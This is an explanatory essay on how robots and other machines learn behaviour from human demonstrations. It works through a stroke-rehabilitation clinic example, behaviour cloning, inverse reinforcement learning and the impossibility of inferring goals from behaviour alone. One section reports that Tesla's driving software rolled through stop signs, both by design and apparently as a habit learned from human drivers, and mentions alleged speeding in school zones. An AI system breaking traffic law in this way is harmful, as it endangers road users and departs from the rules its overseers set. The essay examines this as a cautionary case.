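# Implicit normative assumptions when machines learn behaviour from human demonstration

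## What is learning from demonstration, and what makes a learned action correct?

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods for deriving a machine's behaviour from recordings of people doing a task. To teach a robot to load a dishwasher, for example, someone loads one several times and a program works out a general rule from the recordings. Writing out every movement in advance would be difficult because kitchens and dishes vary. *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) reviews some thirty years of this work and lists many names for it, including programming by demonstration, learning by watching and mimicry, which researchers use inconsistently. Recent textbooks mostly call it imitation learning.

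*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) gives two practical reasons for learning from demonstration. An expert can sometimes show a task more easily than anyone can program it or express it as a score for the machine to maximise, and letting a robot explore by trial and error can be costly or unsafe. However, a recording contains only what happened, not whether the person acted well or why she acted, and the robot's designers still have to treat some part of it as the right thing to do.

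### A recording from a clinic

For example, a therapist in a rehabilitation clinic asks a stroke patient, whose right arm is weak, to reach for a cup on the table. He does not move. After two seconds she takes his forearm and guides it to the cup. Cameras and motion sensors record the position of his arm, the time since her request and the movement of her hands. An engineer later uses this log and several hundred like it to train a robotic arm support that will run the same exercise.

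The log records her movement but not her reason for it. It would be the same whether she made a clinical judgement about this patient on this day, lifts everyone's arm at two seconds out of habit, or was hurrying because the waiting room was full.

A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing a task, usually as pairs of situation and action. Here, one pair consists of the situation "two seconds since the request, arm still" and the action "lift the forearm". *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes a common set-up in which a person steers the machine by keyboard or joystick, which yields such pairs without any access to how the person decides. The therapist is also a demonstrator, although she was treating a patient and not trying to teach a machine. The clinic log therefore lacks the extra help that a deliberate teacher gives. Chernova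 and Thomaz describe how adults who teach children exaggerate the important part of a movement, arrange objects within reach and adjust the difficulty as they go.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. "If the arm is still after two seconds, lift it" is only part of a policy. A complete policy must also cover situations that nobody recorded, such as a patient who starts to move and then stops halfway.

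*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer has 100 recorded moments in which two seconds have passed and the arm is still, and that the therapist lifted in 90 of them and waited in 10. Training adjusts the policy to minimise a penalty. Santana gives the usual penalty for a choice between separate actions as −ln π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action a in the situation s. The penalty is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. Over these 100 moments, a policy that lifts with probability 0.9 has the smallest average penalty, about 0.33, while a policy that waits with probability 0.9 has an average penalty of 2.08. The penalty doesn't measure the patient's recovery. If the engineer then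 has the robot always take its most probable action, it will lift every time, even though the therapist waited in 10 of the recorded moments.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation for how good it is. One reward function for the clinic might give a point for every completed reach, whoever moved the arm. Another might give a point for every reach that the patient begins himself. Lifting the arm at two seconds scores well under the first but removes the chance of a point under the second.

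*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function that a demonstrator seems to pursue. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.) From hundreds of lifts at two seconds, a program might infer that the therapist values completed reaches highly and the patient's own attempts little. The engineer can then compute a policy for the same values with a different robot or a different table. The inference depends on an assumption about how people get from what they want to what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this process, rational or not, the *planner* in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A therapist who cares a great deal about the patient's own attempts but loses patience after two seconds would produce the same log, and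 Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is not enough to determine which kind of therapist she is.

The terms programming by example and programming by demonstration appeared in software research in the mid-1980s, for systems that let people automate a job by doing it. The macro recorder in a photo editor is the simplest surviving case. In robotics, operators guided an arm through a series of positions and the arm played them back, which worked on assembly lines where every part was the same. Once parts varied, the robot had to generalise, and the first attempts relied on asking the user what he intended. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau described ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from human driving, and in 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning is still in everyday use. *Physical AI* (2026),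 a survey of robot learning, begins its account of imitation learning with it, and warns that a low error in copying does not guarantee that the robot completes the task. Language models also learn from demonstration, since much of their training consists of predicting the next word in text that people wrote. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that this objective favours replicating human text.

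### Common, intended and justified behaviour

Even a simple demonstration leaves open what a machine should copy. *A Formalism for Learning from Demonstration* (Billing and Hellström, 2010) describes a robot arm that moves across a table and stops above a green cube. The demonstrator may have meant to teach the path or the end point, and the end point could be a spot on the table, a cube of any colour, or any green object. More demonstrations rule out some of these readings, but Billing and Hellström conclude that in general the learner cannot tell which one is correct without further information. They add that demonstrations can contain mistakes that the learner should not copy.

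In the therapist's case, it is also uncertain what would make a reading correct, and there are at least three candidates. *Common behaviour* is what demonstrators usually do, which an engineer can count. *Intended behaviour* is what they were trying to do, though slips and clumsy equipment can keep it out of the recording. Santana mentions operators who overshoot turns, hesitate or move jerkily because their controls are too coarse, so a perfect copy reproduces faults the operators would rather have avoided. *Justified behaviour* is what there is good reason to do. A therapist can do exactly what she meant to do and still fall short of it, for instance if she trained in a technique that later evidence overturned.

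The table works through the clinic example. The waiting times are again invented, and in every row the log shows a lift at two seconds.

| Why she lifted at two seconds | A robot that follows common behaviour | A robot that follows intended behaviour | A robot that follows justified behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit. She means to give patients five seconds and steps in early without noticing; good clinical reasons favour ten. | Lifts at two seconds | Waits until five seconds, then lifts | Waits until ten seconds, then lifts |
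| A full waiting room. She cut the wait on purpose, to keep to the schedule. | Lifts at two seconds | Lifts at two seconds | Waits, since the robot has no queue |
| Clinical judgement. The patient was exhausted, and she was right to help early. | Lifts at two seconds | Lifts at two seconds | Lifts at two seconds, if the patient is as tired |

The log contains only enough information to fill in the column for common behaviour. In the waiting-room row, the therapist did have a reason, and perhaps a good one: other people needed treatment. But that reason applied to her that afternoon, not to a robot that learns from the recording and works in a patient's living room. In the last row, the action was common, intended and justified in the clinic, but if the sensors did not measure fatigue, a cloned policy will mistakenly lift just as early for a patient who arrives rested.

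More skilful copying does not remove the difficulty. Chernova and Thomaz use three terms from the study of human and animal learning. A learner mimics when it repeats an action without understanding its purpose, emulates when it reaches the same result by its own means, and imitates when it repeats the action to get the same result with the same goal. A robot that mimics the therapist lifts on the count of two, while one that emulates her might use a motorised sling to bring the hand to the cup. Both methods rest on the assumption that getting the hand to the cup was worthwhile, however it got there, and a physiotherapist might well dispute that.

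Pairs of situation and action cannot capture the structure of a justification. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, people's preferences derive from their values and reasons, so a list of someone's choices does not directly show what made those choices sensible. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that models that represent values as preferences cannot easily represent that someone values honesty *because* it enables trust. The clinic log has the same limitation, since it records "she waited because he was about to move" and "she waited because her phone rang" as the same entry.

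### Norms and normative assumptions

A *norm* is a standard by which an action counts as correct or mistaken, rather than just common or rare. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) defines norms for computer models as guidelines that promote desired actions and discourage unwanted ones, each with conditions under which an agent may or may not act. The rule "Do not lift before the patient has had a chance to try" has that form. Even if a therapist broke this rule in every session, it would still be a norm, because it is what makes lifting too early a mistake.

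Social scientists also use "norm" more loosely, to mean either what people do (descriptive norms) or what people approve of (injunctive norms). *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) presents a system that learns both kinds from plain-language instruction. What people approve of is closer to what is correct than what they commonly do, but approval doesn't guarantee correctness. The same paper raises the concern that an artificial agent will learn outdated gender standards or racial stereotypes, and argues that avoiding this requires an understanding of standards that transcend particular cultures and times.

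There is some direct evidence that a capable learner can mistake a common behaviour for a norm. *NormGym* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, could infer the rules of a simulated world in which other agents were already following them. The researchers picked eight rules on which the model had a perfect record and gave all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the rule, such as leaving by the same exit or alternating between moving one step and waiting one. The model did as well as before on most of the rules but worse on the two that forbade using a particular door. In one case, it took the other agents' pauses as evidence of queueing and right of way and missed the door restriction. The failure is limited, but the model had some help, since the simulation never attached a sanction to the irrelevant habit. A learner working from a clinic log would not have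 this help, because the log contains no sanctions at all.

A *normative assumption* is an assumption about what is good or rational that a learner needs in order to interpret observed behaviour but cannot establish from that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term for the assumptions about reward and planner that must be built into a program before it can infer a person's goals. They connect it to David Hume's argument that facts about what is do not imply conclusions about what ought to be without some extra premise. "What this therapist usually does is good for the patient" is a normative assumption, whereas anyone with a faster camera can check the ordinary assumption that an arm does not jump between two camera frames. Machine-learning researchers call both *bias*, their technical term for any basis other than fit with the data on which a program prefers one generalisation to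 another. Much of this bias is harmless engineering, which makes the normative part easy to overlook.

A program can act on a normative assumption that nobody has written into it. The behaviour-cloning program for the clinic is instructed to reduce a penalty, which rises as the policy gives less probability to what the therapist did. The robot therefore behaves much as it would if its code included a rule that the therapist is right. The textbooks do state the assumption. Gammelli and colleagues write that imitation learning assumes an expert who provides optimal, or at least good, behaviour, and Santana writes that behaviour cloning assumes an expert who acts optimally. However, an engineer who runs a standard training library may never have read either statement.

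In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give two reasons why such assumptions go unstated. Some seem too trivial to mention, for example that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others are missed because people are often not conscious of holding them. Programmers may then build them in without realising it, when they correct "obvious errors" or attach labels that look factual but carry a value judgement. In the clinic, an engineer might trim long pauses from the log as dead time, and so delete the moments when the therapist waited. An engineer might also mark each trial a "success" when the hand reaches the cup, which assumes that it doesn't matter who moved the hand.

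A cloned policy's predictions of what the therapist would do become a standard of conduct once a motor uses them to move a patient's arm. The same predictions shown only on a screen would be accurate or inaccurate, but would contain no norm. One practical response is to choose the demonstrator carefully. Gammelli and colleagues list the choice of expert among the basic design decisions, and caution that imitation may perform poorly where the expert's behaviour is suboptimal or inconsistent. This is sound advice, but somebody has to judge which therapist is good, and that judgement brings in a norm from outside the log. *Full-Stack Alignment* argues, about methods that learn people's values from their preferences, that designers should acknowledge this kind of dependence explicitly. For the arm support, that would mean writing down a sentence such as "lift at two seconds, because our therapists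 usually do", which a clinician could read and dispute before the robot was used on a patient.

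## What does a program that copies a person take for granted?

A rule such as "lift at two seconds, because our therapists usually do" results from decisions made before training starts. Someone decides whom to record, what to record about each moment, which recordings to throw away and which measure of error training will reduce. Each of these seemingly technical choices helps determine what counts as correct behaviour for the robot.

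### From the clinic to the training file

Billing and Hellström list "who to imitate" as one of the field's four standing problems, alongside what, how and when to imitate. Suppose the clinic employs ten therapists. If the engineer records everyone, the therapists who work the most shifts have the most influence on the robot. If she records only the most senior therapist, she makes seniority the standard. If she records the therapists whose patients recover best, a therapist who treats the mildest cases would look like the best model.

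The engineer also chooses which features of each moment to keep. According to Billing and Hellström, a description of the situation should include only what is relevant to the task, which is very difficult to identify when the task is unknown. The engineer therefore has to know the task to choose the features, even though the demonstrations were meant to reveal it. If the file contains the arm's position and the time since the request but nothing about the patient's face, two moments that looked quite different to the therapist become the same situation. The robot then has to treat them alike, which assumes that a grimace is never a reason to help sooner.

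Sometimes a robot's sensors pick up more than the demonstrator does. *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations* (Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues, 2006) describes a teacher who shows a robot how to assemble a structure and declares it finished because something blocks her view of a part that is still loose. A robot that can see the loose part may conclude that fastening it doesn't matter. The paper's own robot, Leonardo, keeps a separate record of what the teacher can see and uses it to interpret her actions. This allowed it to learn the intended task from demonstrations that would otherwise have been ambiguous. The method still assumes that what the teacher does makes sense given what she sees.

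Next the engineer cleans the file and has to decide whether to delete trials in which the hand never reached the cup. In one of these, the therapist might have waited ten seconds while the patient strained to move and got halfway. Whether that trial succeeded depends on whether the exercise was meant to get the patient to reach the cup or to try. If the engineer deletes it as a bad example, they are assuming that the goal was to reach the cup.

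### What the training objective rewards

Call the pairs of situation and action that survive the cleaning (s₁, a₁) to (s_N, a_N). Minimising the penalty −ln π(a | s) over all of them is the same as making this sum as large as possible:

ln π(a₁ | s₁) + ln π(a₂ | s₂) + … + ln π(a_N | s_N)

Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, the policy that maximizes this objective is the one that would be most likely to choose all the recorded actions if it faced the recorded situations one by one. Under this objective, a policy succeeds to the extent that it agrees with the recorded actions.

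The sum does not measure what the policy would do when it departs from the therapist. Suppose she lifted the arm at some moment and the policy gives lifting a probability of 0.9. The score for that moment is ln 0.9 whether the remaining 0.1 goes to waiting another second or to pushing the arm back onto the table, though the difference would matter a good deal to a patient.

Counting every pair once is another choice. If the log has ten entries per second, a therapist who waits two seconds before she lifts contributes 20 waiting entries, and one who waits eight seconds contributes 80. If seven therapists wait two seconds and three wait eight, the slower three supply 240 of the 380 waiting entries. An engineer who wanted each therapist to count equally would have to reweight the file, and would need a reason to do so.

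### Ten therapists and three right answers

Of those same ten therapists, seven help after 2 seconds and three after 8. The engineer now wants the robot to learn a single number, how many seconds to wait.

A common choice is to minimise the total squared error, which is 7(x − 2)² + 3(x − 8)² if the robot waits x seconds. The total is smallest where its slope, 14(x − 2) + 6(x − 8), equals zero. This gives 20x = 76, so the robot waits 3.8 seconds, although none of the therapists did. Squared error favours a compromise because it penalises one large disagreement more than several small ones. Here the compromise may suit nobody, since the robot steps in later than the therapists who wait 2 seconds and gives the patient less than half the 8 seconds that the others allow.

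The engineer could instead train a model of the full distribution. If p is the probability of helping at 2 seconds and 1 − p the probability of helping at 8, the sum of log probabilities is 7 ln p + 3 ln(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.7. A robot that draws its waiting time from this model reproduces the split. But even if each of the ten therapists was consistent, the robot could help the same patient after 2 seconds on Monday and after 8 on Tuesday, for no reason connected with him. Choosing this model assumes that the differences between therapists are part of the behaviour to copy.

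Finally, the robot could always take the most frequent action, which yields 2 seconds. This treats the majority as right and ignores the three slower therapists. They might be the only ones on the staff who have kept up with research on recovery, or they might be inattentive, and the ten numbers would be the same either way.

The result of maximising the sum of log probabilities also depends on which distributions the policy may use. If the engineer allows only a bell curve with centre μ and fixed width σ, the log probability of a recorded time a is −(a − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant. Maximising the sum is then the same as minimising the squared error, which puts the centre at 3.8 again. If the engineer allows a distribution with two peaks, the same objective on the same data gives the 70/30 split.

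### Algorithms as interpretations of a teacher

Cederborg (2017), in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, argues that any algorithm that learns a policy by interacting with a teacher rests on an interpretation of what the teacher's behaviour means, whether or not the designer stated one. A program that copies actions assumes a particular relation between what the teacher does and what she would like the learner to do. If the system is meant to do what she would like, that assumption can be more or less accurate, and researchers can compare it with others.

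A program that imitates its teacher's actions assumes that the teacher wants it to act as he does. Cederborg's counterexample is a teacher who eats candy in front of the television. He may not want the learner to do the same, and he may not like what the candy does to his teeth, though he understands the consequence. More data about when he eats candy would not solve this problem. Nor would inferring his goal from his actions, if the program assumes that he pursues one clear goal with some random error. A learner that inferred he wanted to damage his teeth, and found a more efficient way to do it, would have misunderstood him at a basic level.

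Even explicit approval needs interpretation. Cederborg discusses a learner that maximises the number of times a teacher presses a "good" button minus the number of times she presses "bad". In experiments by Ho and colleagues, an agent moved to a bad location and then took several good steps back to where it began. People tended to give it more praise than criticism over the whole loop, so a learner that maximised the total would have reason to repeat the loop, including the mistake. The experiment tests an interpretation of approval against what people actually do. Interpretations of demonstrations could be tested in a similar way, for instance by asking therapists which of their own recorded lifts they would want a robot to repeat.

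Cederborg also criticises formal definitions of success in imitation. In a classic framework by Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, success means minimising a distance between the imitator's states and the demonstrator's. He objects that it is unclear where the distance measure should come from, that the framework has no place for other information such as facial expressions, and that it cannot represent a demonstration that went wrong. For example, if someone shoots a basketball at a hoop and usually misses, a learner with an identical body in an identical position could work out the aim and score. Under the distance definition, however, the best it can do is miss in the same way. A robot that threw a ball much further than its teacher, or flew a helicopter better than the pilot who taught it, would likewise be rated as less successful.

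Much robotics research uses closeness to the demonstration as a convenient measure during training, not as the real aim, and then tests how often the robot completes the task. This moves the standard of correctness from the training objective to the test, but somebody still has to define a completed task, which is easy for a basketball shot and hard for stroke rehabilitation. Cederborg's own standard, what the teacher would like the learner to do, is also limited, because the behaviour a teacher intends need not be justified.

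### Selecting good demonstrations

Cederborg finds one remedy in an earlier survey by Argall and colleagues, which is to filter out bad demonstrations before training. He notes that this abandons the survey's own definition of success, which was to approximate whatever function produced the demonstrations. Filtering also requires a way to recognise bad demonstrations. The literature review in *TUCO* (2026) distinguishes methods for assessing a demonstration by its own properties from those based on its usefulness, either for some target data or for the behaviour of the trained policy.

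The simplest property for judging a demonstration is its duration, which a recent project on folding T-shirts used to sort demonstrations into quality tiers. Other researchers prefer smooth movements or varied ones. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) uses the mutual information between situations and actions, which measures how much knowing the situation tells you about the action. This method measured the quality of demonstrations better than several earlier ones. Long pauses distort the score because the next action during a pause is very easy to predict, so the paper recommends filtering them out. That is sensible for most manipulation tasks, but the pauses in the clinic log matter.

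A demonstration can be useful in several senses. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) counts a recorded action as good if it has a strong estimated influence on how the policy handles a separate set of validation examples. The paper reports success rates up to 23.2% better than rival methods in simulation and up to 30.0% better on real robots. Its standard of quality depends partly on the validation set, which somebody had to choose. *CUPID* (2025) instead estimates how much each demonstration contributes to the policy's performance when the robot runs the task, and finds that choosing demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality can do worse than choosing at random. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives a reason why a competent person's demonstration may be a bad one for a robot to learn from. A person can easily pick up a spoon by the edge of its head, but the spoon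 may slip out of a robot's grip.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, compared several of these ideas under the same conditions. They used simulated robot-arm tasks with 300 successful demonstrations each, and ran most of their tests on two tasks demonstrated by six operators of three skill levels. They used different measures to select a quarter, half or three quarters of the demonstrations, then compared policies trained on these selections with policies trained on random selections of the same size and on all the demonstrations.

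One popular score is meant to reflect the frequencies in the arm's movement, but Xu and colleagues proved that it equals the square of the recording's length multiplied by the average squared distance of the hand from a reference point. That distance hardly varied within a task, so ranking by the score was almost the same as ranking by length (a correlation of 0.999 on the task *square*, in which the arm fits a square nut over a peg). Shuffling the positions into a random order would leave the score unchanged, so it cannot distinguish a smooth movement from a jerky one. A researcher who uses it to select smooth movements could in fact be selecting fast ones.

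On *square*, policies trained on the shortest half of the recordings succeeded in 76.5% of trials, compared with 70.7% for a random half and 79.7% for all 300. When the researchers kept only the shortest quarter, 60 of the 75 recordings came from the more skilled operators, yet success was 63.0%, almost the same as the 62.5% for a random quarter. Selecting by a diversity measure kept just two recordings from the more skilled group, and success was 41.7%. Skill isn't the whole explanation, since two other diversity-based selections contained identical numbers from each skill group but led to success rates of 47.0% and 58.0%.

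After correcting for multiple comparisons, Xu and colleagues found no selection that significantly beat training on everything. Useful gains remain possible, since the best selection on *square* reached 82.4%, and the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the full set runs from 0.9 percentage points worse to 6.4 better. The estimates also depended on how they scored the policies. When they took the best result from several stages of training, with 50 trials at each, keeping the shortest three quarters of the demonstrations appeared to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested only the final policy from the same training runs, over 200 trials and with a different random seed, success was 80.5% for the full set and 79.5% for the selection.

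These experiments concern tasks where success is uncontroversial, such as putting a nut on a peg. If the engineer in the clinic used the same methods, selecting demonstrations by length would mean discarding those of the three therapists who wait 8 seconds before discarding any from the seven who wait 2. Selecting by task success would have a similar effect if she counted a success whenever the hand reached the cup.

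### Cars that learn from drivers who roll through stop signs

Driving offers a public example of common behaviour conflicting with a written rule. Most US states require a full stop at a stop sign, as The Drive notes, but many drivers only slow down. Tesla has faced this conflict twice with its "Full Self-Driving" software, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to pay attention.

Tesla first made its cars roll through stop signs by design, rather than by having them learn it from drivers. A function introduced in October 2020 let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists seven conditions for it. For example, the driver had to have enabled the function, the car had to detect no relevant traffic and no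 cyclists or pedestrians nearby, and the roads had to have limits of 30 miles per hour or less. Tesla knew of no resulting collisions, but agreed to disable the function on 53,822 cars after meeting the regulator. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). This amounts to claiming that rolling through an empty junction is justified, whatever the law requires. The recall report, however, states that entering without a complete stop may increase the risk of a collision.

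*Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a live-streamed drive with a new version of Tesla's driving software. Musk said that the software had no line of code telling the car to stop at a stop sign and that it had learned from videos of human driving. At one junction the car slowed down at the sign, drove over the painted line and carried on. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that, according to Tesla's data, only 0.5% of people actually stop. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

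If 5 of every 1,000 recorded approaches end in a full stop, a policy that maximises the sum of log probabilities will give stopping a probability of about 0.005, unless something else in the scene predicts it. To bring the law in, an engineer could count each full stop 199 times, which would make full stops as influential as rolling ones, or add an explicit rule to the finished policy. The 0.5% figure is Tesla's own, and reports of it differ. According to Notebookcheck, it is the share of drivers who come to a complete halt at *all* stop signs. Someone who stops properly at nine signs out of ten would then be in the other 99.5%, and a car that copied such drivers might stop most of the time.

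Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, according to Teslarati, mentions a federal study of whether self-driving cars may imitate human habits that blur traffic rules, such as creeping at stop signs. More recent federal inquiries have concerned other violations. In January 2026, Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reported on an investigation of 2.9 million cars, which NHTSA opened after complaints of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. On 9 October 2026, the regulator began to review a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). Lambert's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026) reports a fatal crash in New Jersey in which Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on. That doesn't establish that the software caused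 the crash, let alone that it had learned to run stop signs from human drivers.

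## Can the demonstrator's goal be worked out from behaviour alone?

A robot that copies ordinary drivers will roll through stop signs, and one that copies the therapist will lift at two seconds. Inverse reinforcement learning seems to avoid this, because a therapist who values her patients' own attempts but loses patience could train a robot that pursues her aim without copying her impatience. To do this, the program has to separate what she wants from how well she pursues it, using her behaviour alone.

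To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program already has the therapist's entire policy, π, including what she would do in situations that nobody recorded, so further observation would add nothing. The program must then split π into her reward function, R, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and her planner, p, which contains all her skill, habits and biases. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with her behaviour if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner turns the reward function into her policy.

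### One lift, three explanations

Take a single situation, in which two seconds have passed and the arm is still, and two possible actions, help and wait. The therapist always helps. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

- She values helping (help scores 1, wait scores −1), and her planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- She values waiting (help scores −1, wait scores 1), and her planner perversely picks the action with the lowest reward.
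- She has a fixed habit. Her planner returns "help" whatever she values, and in fact she values neither action (both score 0).

A machine that settles on one of these readings uses that reading's reward function but not its planner, because it is meant to serve her goal better than she does. It helps under the reading that she is rational and waits under the reading that she is perverse. If the reading is that she acts from habit and values nothing, the machine has no basis for choosing, so we assume it tosses a coin. The table shows its loss in each case, which is the reward of the best action minus the reward of the action it takes.

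| What the machine concludes | What it does | Loss if she values helping | Loss if she values waiting | Loss if she values neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational and values helping | Helps | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| She is perverse and values waiting | Waits | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| She acts from habit and values neither | Tosses a coin | 1 on average | 1 on average | 0 |

These losses are measured by the therapist's values. The patient's recovery appears in the table only if she happens to care about it.

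The proof of the general theorem uses the same idea as the habit explanation. For any policy π, there is a planner p that returns π whatever reward function it receives. So p(R) = π for every reward function R, and every pair (p, R) is compatible with π. Even complete knowledge of what the therapist does therefore rules out no reward function. Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities (for instance, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged), but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that watching the person in more tasks need not resolve this one.

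The theorem also shows that if an engineer chooses the planner in advance, and that planner can produce π at all, then some reward function will make it do so. A program that assumes the therapist is perfectly rational can therefore always find goals that make her look perfectly rational, so finding them is no evidence that she is.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the loss *regret*, and they borrow a bound on it from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who had studied machines with a corrupted reward signal. If the machine follows policy m, then

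largest regret of m over all reward functions ≥ ½ × largest regret of any policy over all reward functions.

The clinic example shows where the half comes from. The largest possible loss is 2. A machine that helps with probability q loses 2(1 − q) on average if the therapist values helping and 2q if she values waiting. These losses add up to 2, so one of them must be at least 1, half the largest possible loss. A coin toss makes both equal to 1, so it is the most cautious choice. This bound is for the worst case, and a machine may usually lose less, but behaviour alone gives no protection against losing this much.

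### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Machine learning has many theorems of this kind, called no-free-lunch theorems, and researchers usually get round them by preferring simple explanations. Infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a graph, yet a program that favours simple curves often predicts the eleventh point well. One might hope that the same preference would help identify a demonstrator's goal, since the explanation that a therapist wants her patients to recover and is a little impatient seems simpler than the explanation that she wants the opposite and constantly makes mistakes.

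To test this hope, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. A million random digits have much higher complexity than a million zeros, because a short loop can print the zeros but a program that prints the random digits has to contain them.

They then construct three pairs that they call degenerate, because each fits the policy perfectly but we can learn nothing sensible from it about the person. The first combines the planner that always returns π with a reward of 0 for everything. The second combines a "greedy" planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the therapist would do and 0 to anything else. The third reverses the greedy pair, so everything she would do gets −1 and her planner picks the action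 with the lowest immediate reward.

A machine that used the greedy pair would infer that the therapist wants to do exactly what she does, including her mistakes. The best policy for that goal is π itself, so inverse reinforcement learning would produce the same policy as behaviour cloning. If the machine used the reversed pair, its goal would be to avoid everything she does.

All three pairs are close to the simplest possible. Write K for Kolmogorov complexity and let (p, R) be any compatible pair. A program that outputs the pair needs only a short addition to output the policy, namely an instruction to apply p to R:

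K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

A program that outputs the policy likewise needs only a short addition to output a degenerate pair, such as "score 1 if the action matches π":

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b

A degenerate pair is therefore at most a + b longer than any compatible pair, including the one that correctly describes the therapist. The constants a and b depend on the programming language but not on the therapist.

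A similar argument applies to planner-reward pairs that look sensible. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of the reward function before it plans, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, and the two extra minus signs hardly lengthen the program. The impatient therapist's behaviour therefore fits two explanations that are almost equally simple. She may value her patients' attempts, or she may want them to stop trying and consistently work against her own wishes. In both cases she loses patience after two seconds. A machine that adopted the second goal and pursued it competently would discourage patients from moving their arms.

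Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the pair with a reward of 0 isn't ruled out if the measure also counts running time, and that the other two aren't ruled out if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting only the complexity of the planner, or only that of the reward function, fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. A rule that the two parts must be about equally complex would exclude these three pairs, but an engineer could build others that divide the complexity in any proportion. In an introductory note to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and only suggests that the many other ways machine-learning programs favour simple models would fail too.

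### What they proved and what they conjectured

The theorem that every reward function is compatible with every policy holds without conditions, but the results on simplicity depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the correct account of the therapist and every other pair takes a million symbols, which would make the right explanation the simplest. Complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a reasonable language should express operations such as "apply p to R" and "reverse the sign" in a few symbols, and they prove their results for languages of that sort, though they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. However, building the right answer into the language requires the knowledge that simplicity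 was meant to supply.

The size of the constants matters too. The standard way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit of program, so an explanation 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann treat small differences in length as negligible. In principle, a few bits could favour the therapist over her double, but this advantage could come from notation alone. Many engineers write programs that minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward, and in a language built around minimising, the double might have the shorter program.

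Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones. They describe their arguments as mostly qualitative. One is that a full account of someone's biases needs detail that the degenerate pairs do not contain. Anchoring, for example, is the tendency to offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. A full account would have to specify how strong anchoring is for this person and why it seems to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. They also argue that judgements of rationality are contingent. When Slovic and Tversky studied a well-known puzzle about choices between gambles in 1974, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method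 of extracting a person's goals from her conduct without finding one.

The conjecture could still be false. The shortest program for the therapist's policy might calculate what an impatient person who values her patients' attempts would do. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible account and be slightly longer than it. Evidence that human biases are complicated doesn't rule this out, because a sensible account can be complicated and still be the simplest way to generate someone's behaviour. The failure of past searches is better evidence for the conjecture, but Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it is not a proof.

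Referees for the NIPS conference (2018) raised some of these points in their published reviews of the submitted version. One wrote that the regret theorem was already in the work of Everitt and colleagues, asked for an upper limit on the constant, and found the complexity assumption unjustified, but raised the paper's score after being persuaded by the authors' reply on that last point. Another objected that existing methods perform well enough in practice without guaranteeing that they find the true reward. That defence is fair when someone can check performance directly, as with a nut on a peg, but weaker in the clinic, where people can disagree about what counts as success.

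### From "is" to "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann apply Hume's argument to their theorem by treating behaviour as what *is*, the reward function as what *ought* to be, and the extra premise as an assumption about the planner.

A probability calculation shows how this premise affects the conclusion. Suppose the engineer considers it equally likely that the therapist values helping or waiting, and gives a 99% chance that she is rational and a 1% chance that she is perverse. After the program sees her help, only two combinations remain possible. Either she is rational and values helping (0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495), or she is perverse and values waiting (0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005). The program therefore assigns a 99% probability to her valuing helping. If the engineer had given her an even chance of being rational, that figure would have been 50%. Observing a thousand more lifts would change neither figure,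 because both combinations predict all of them.

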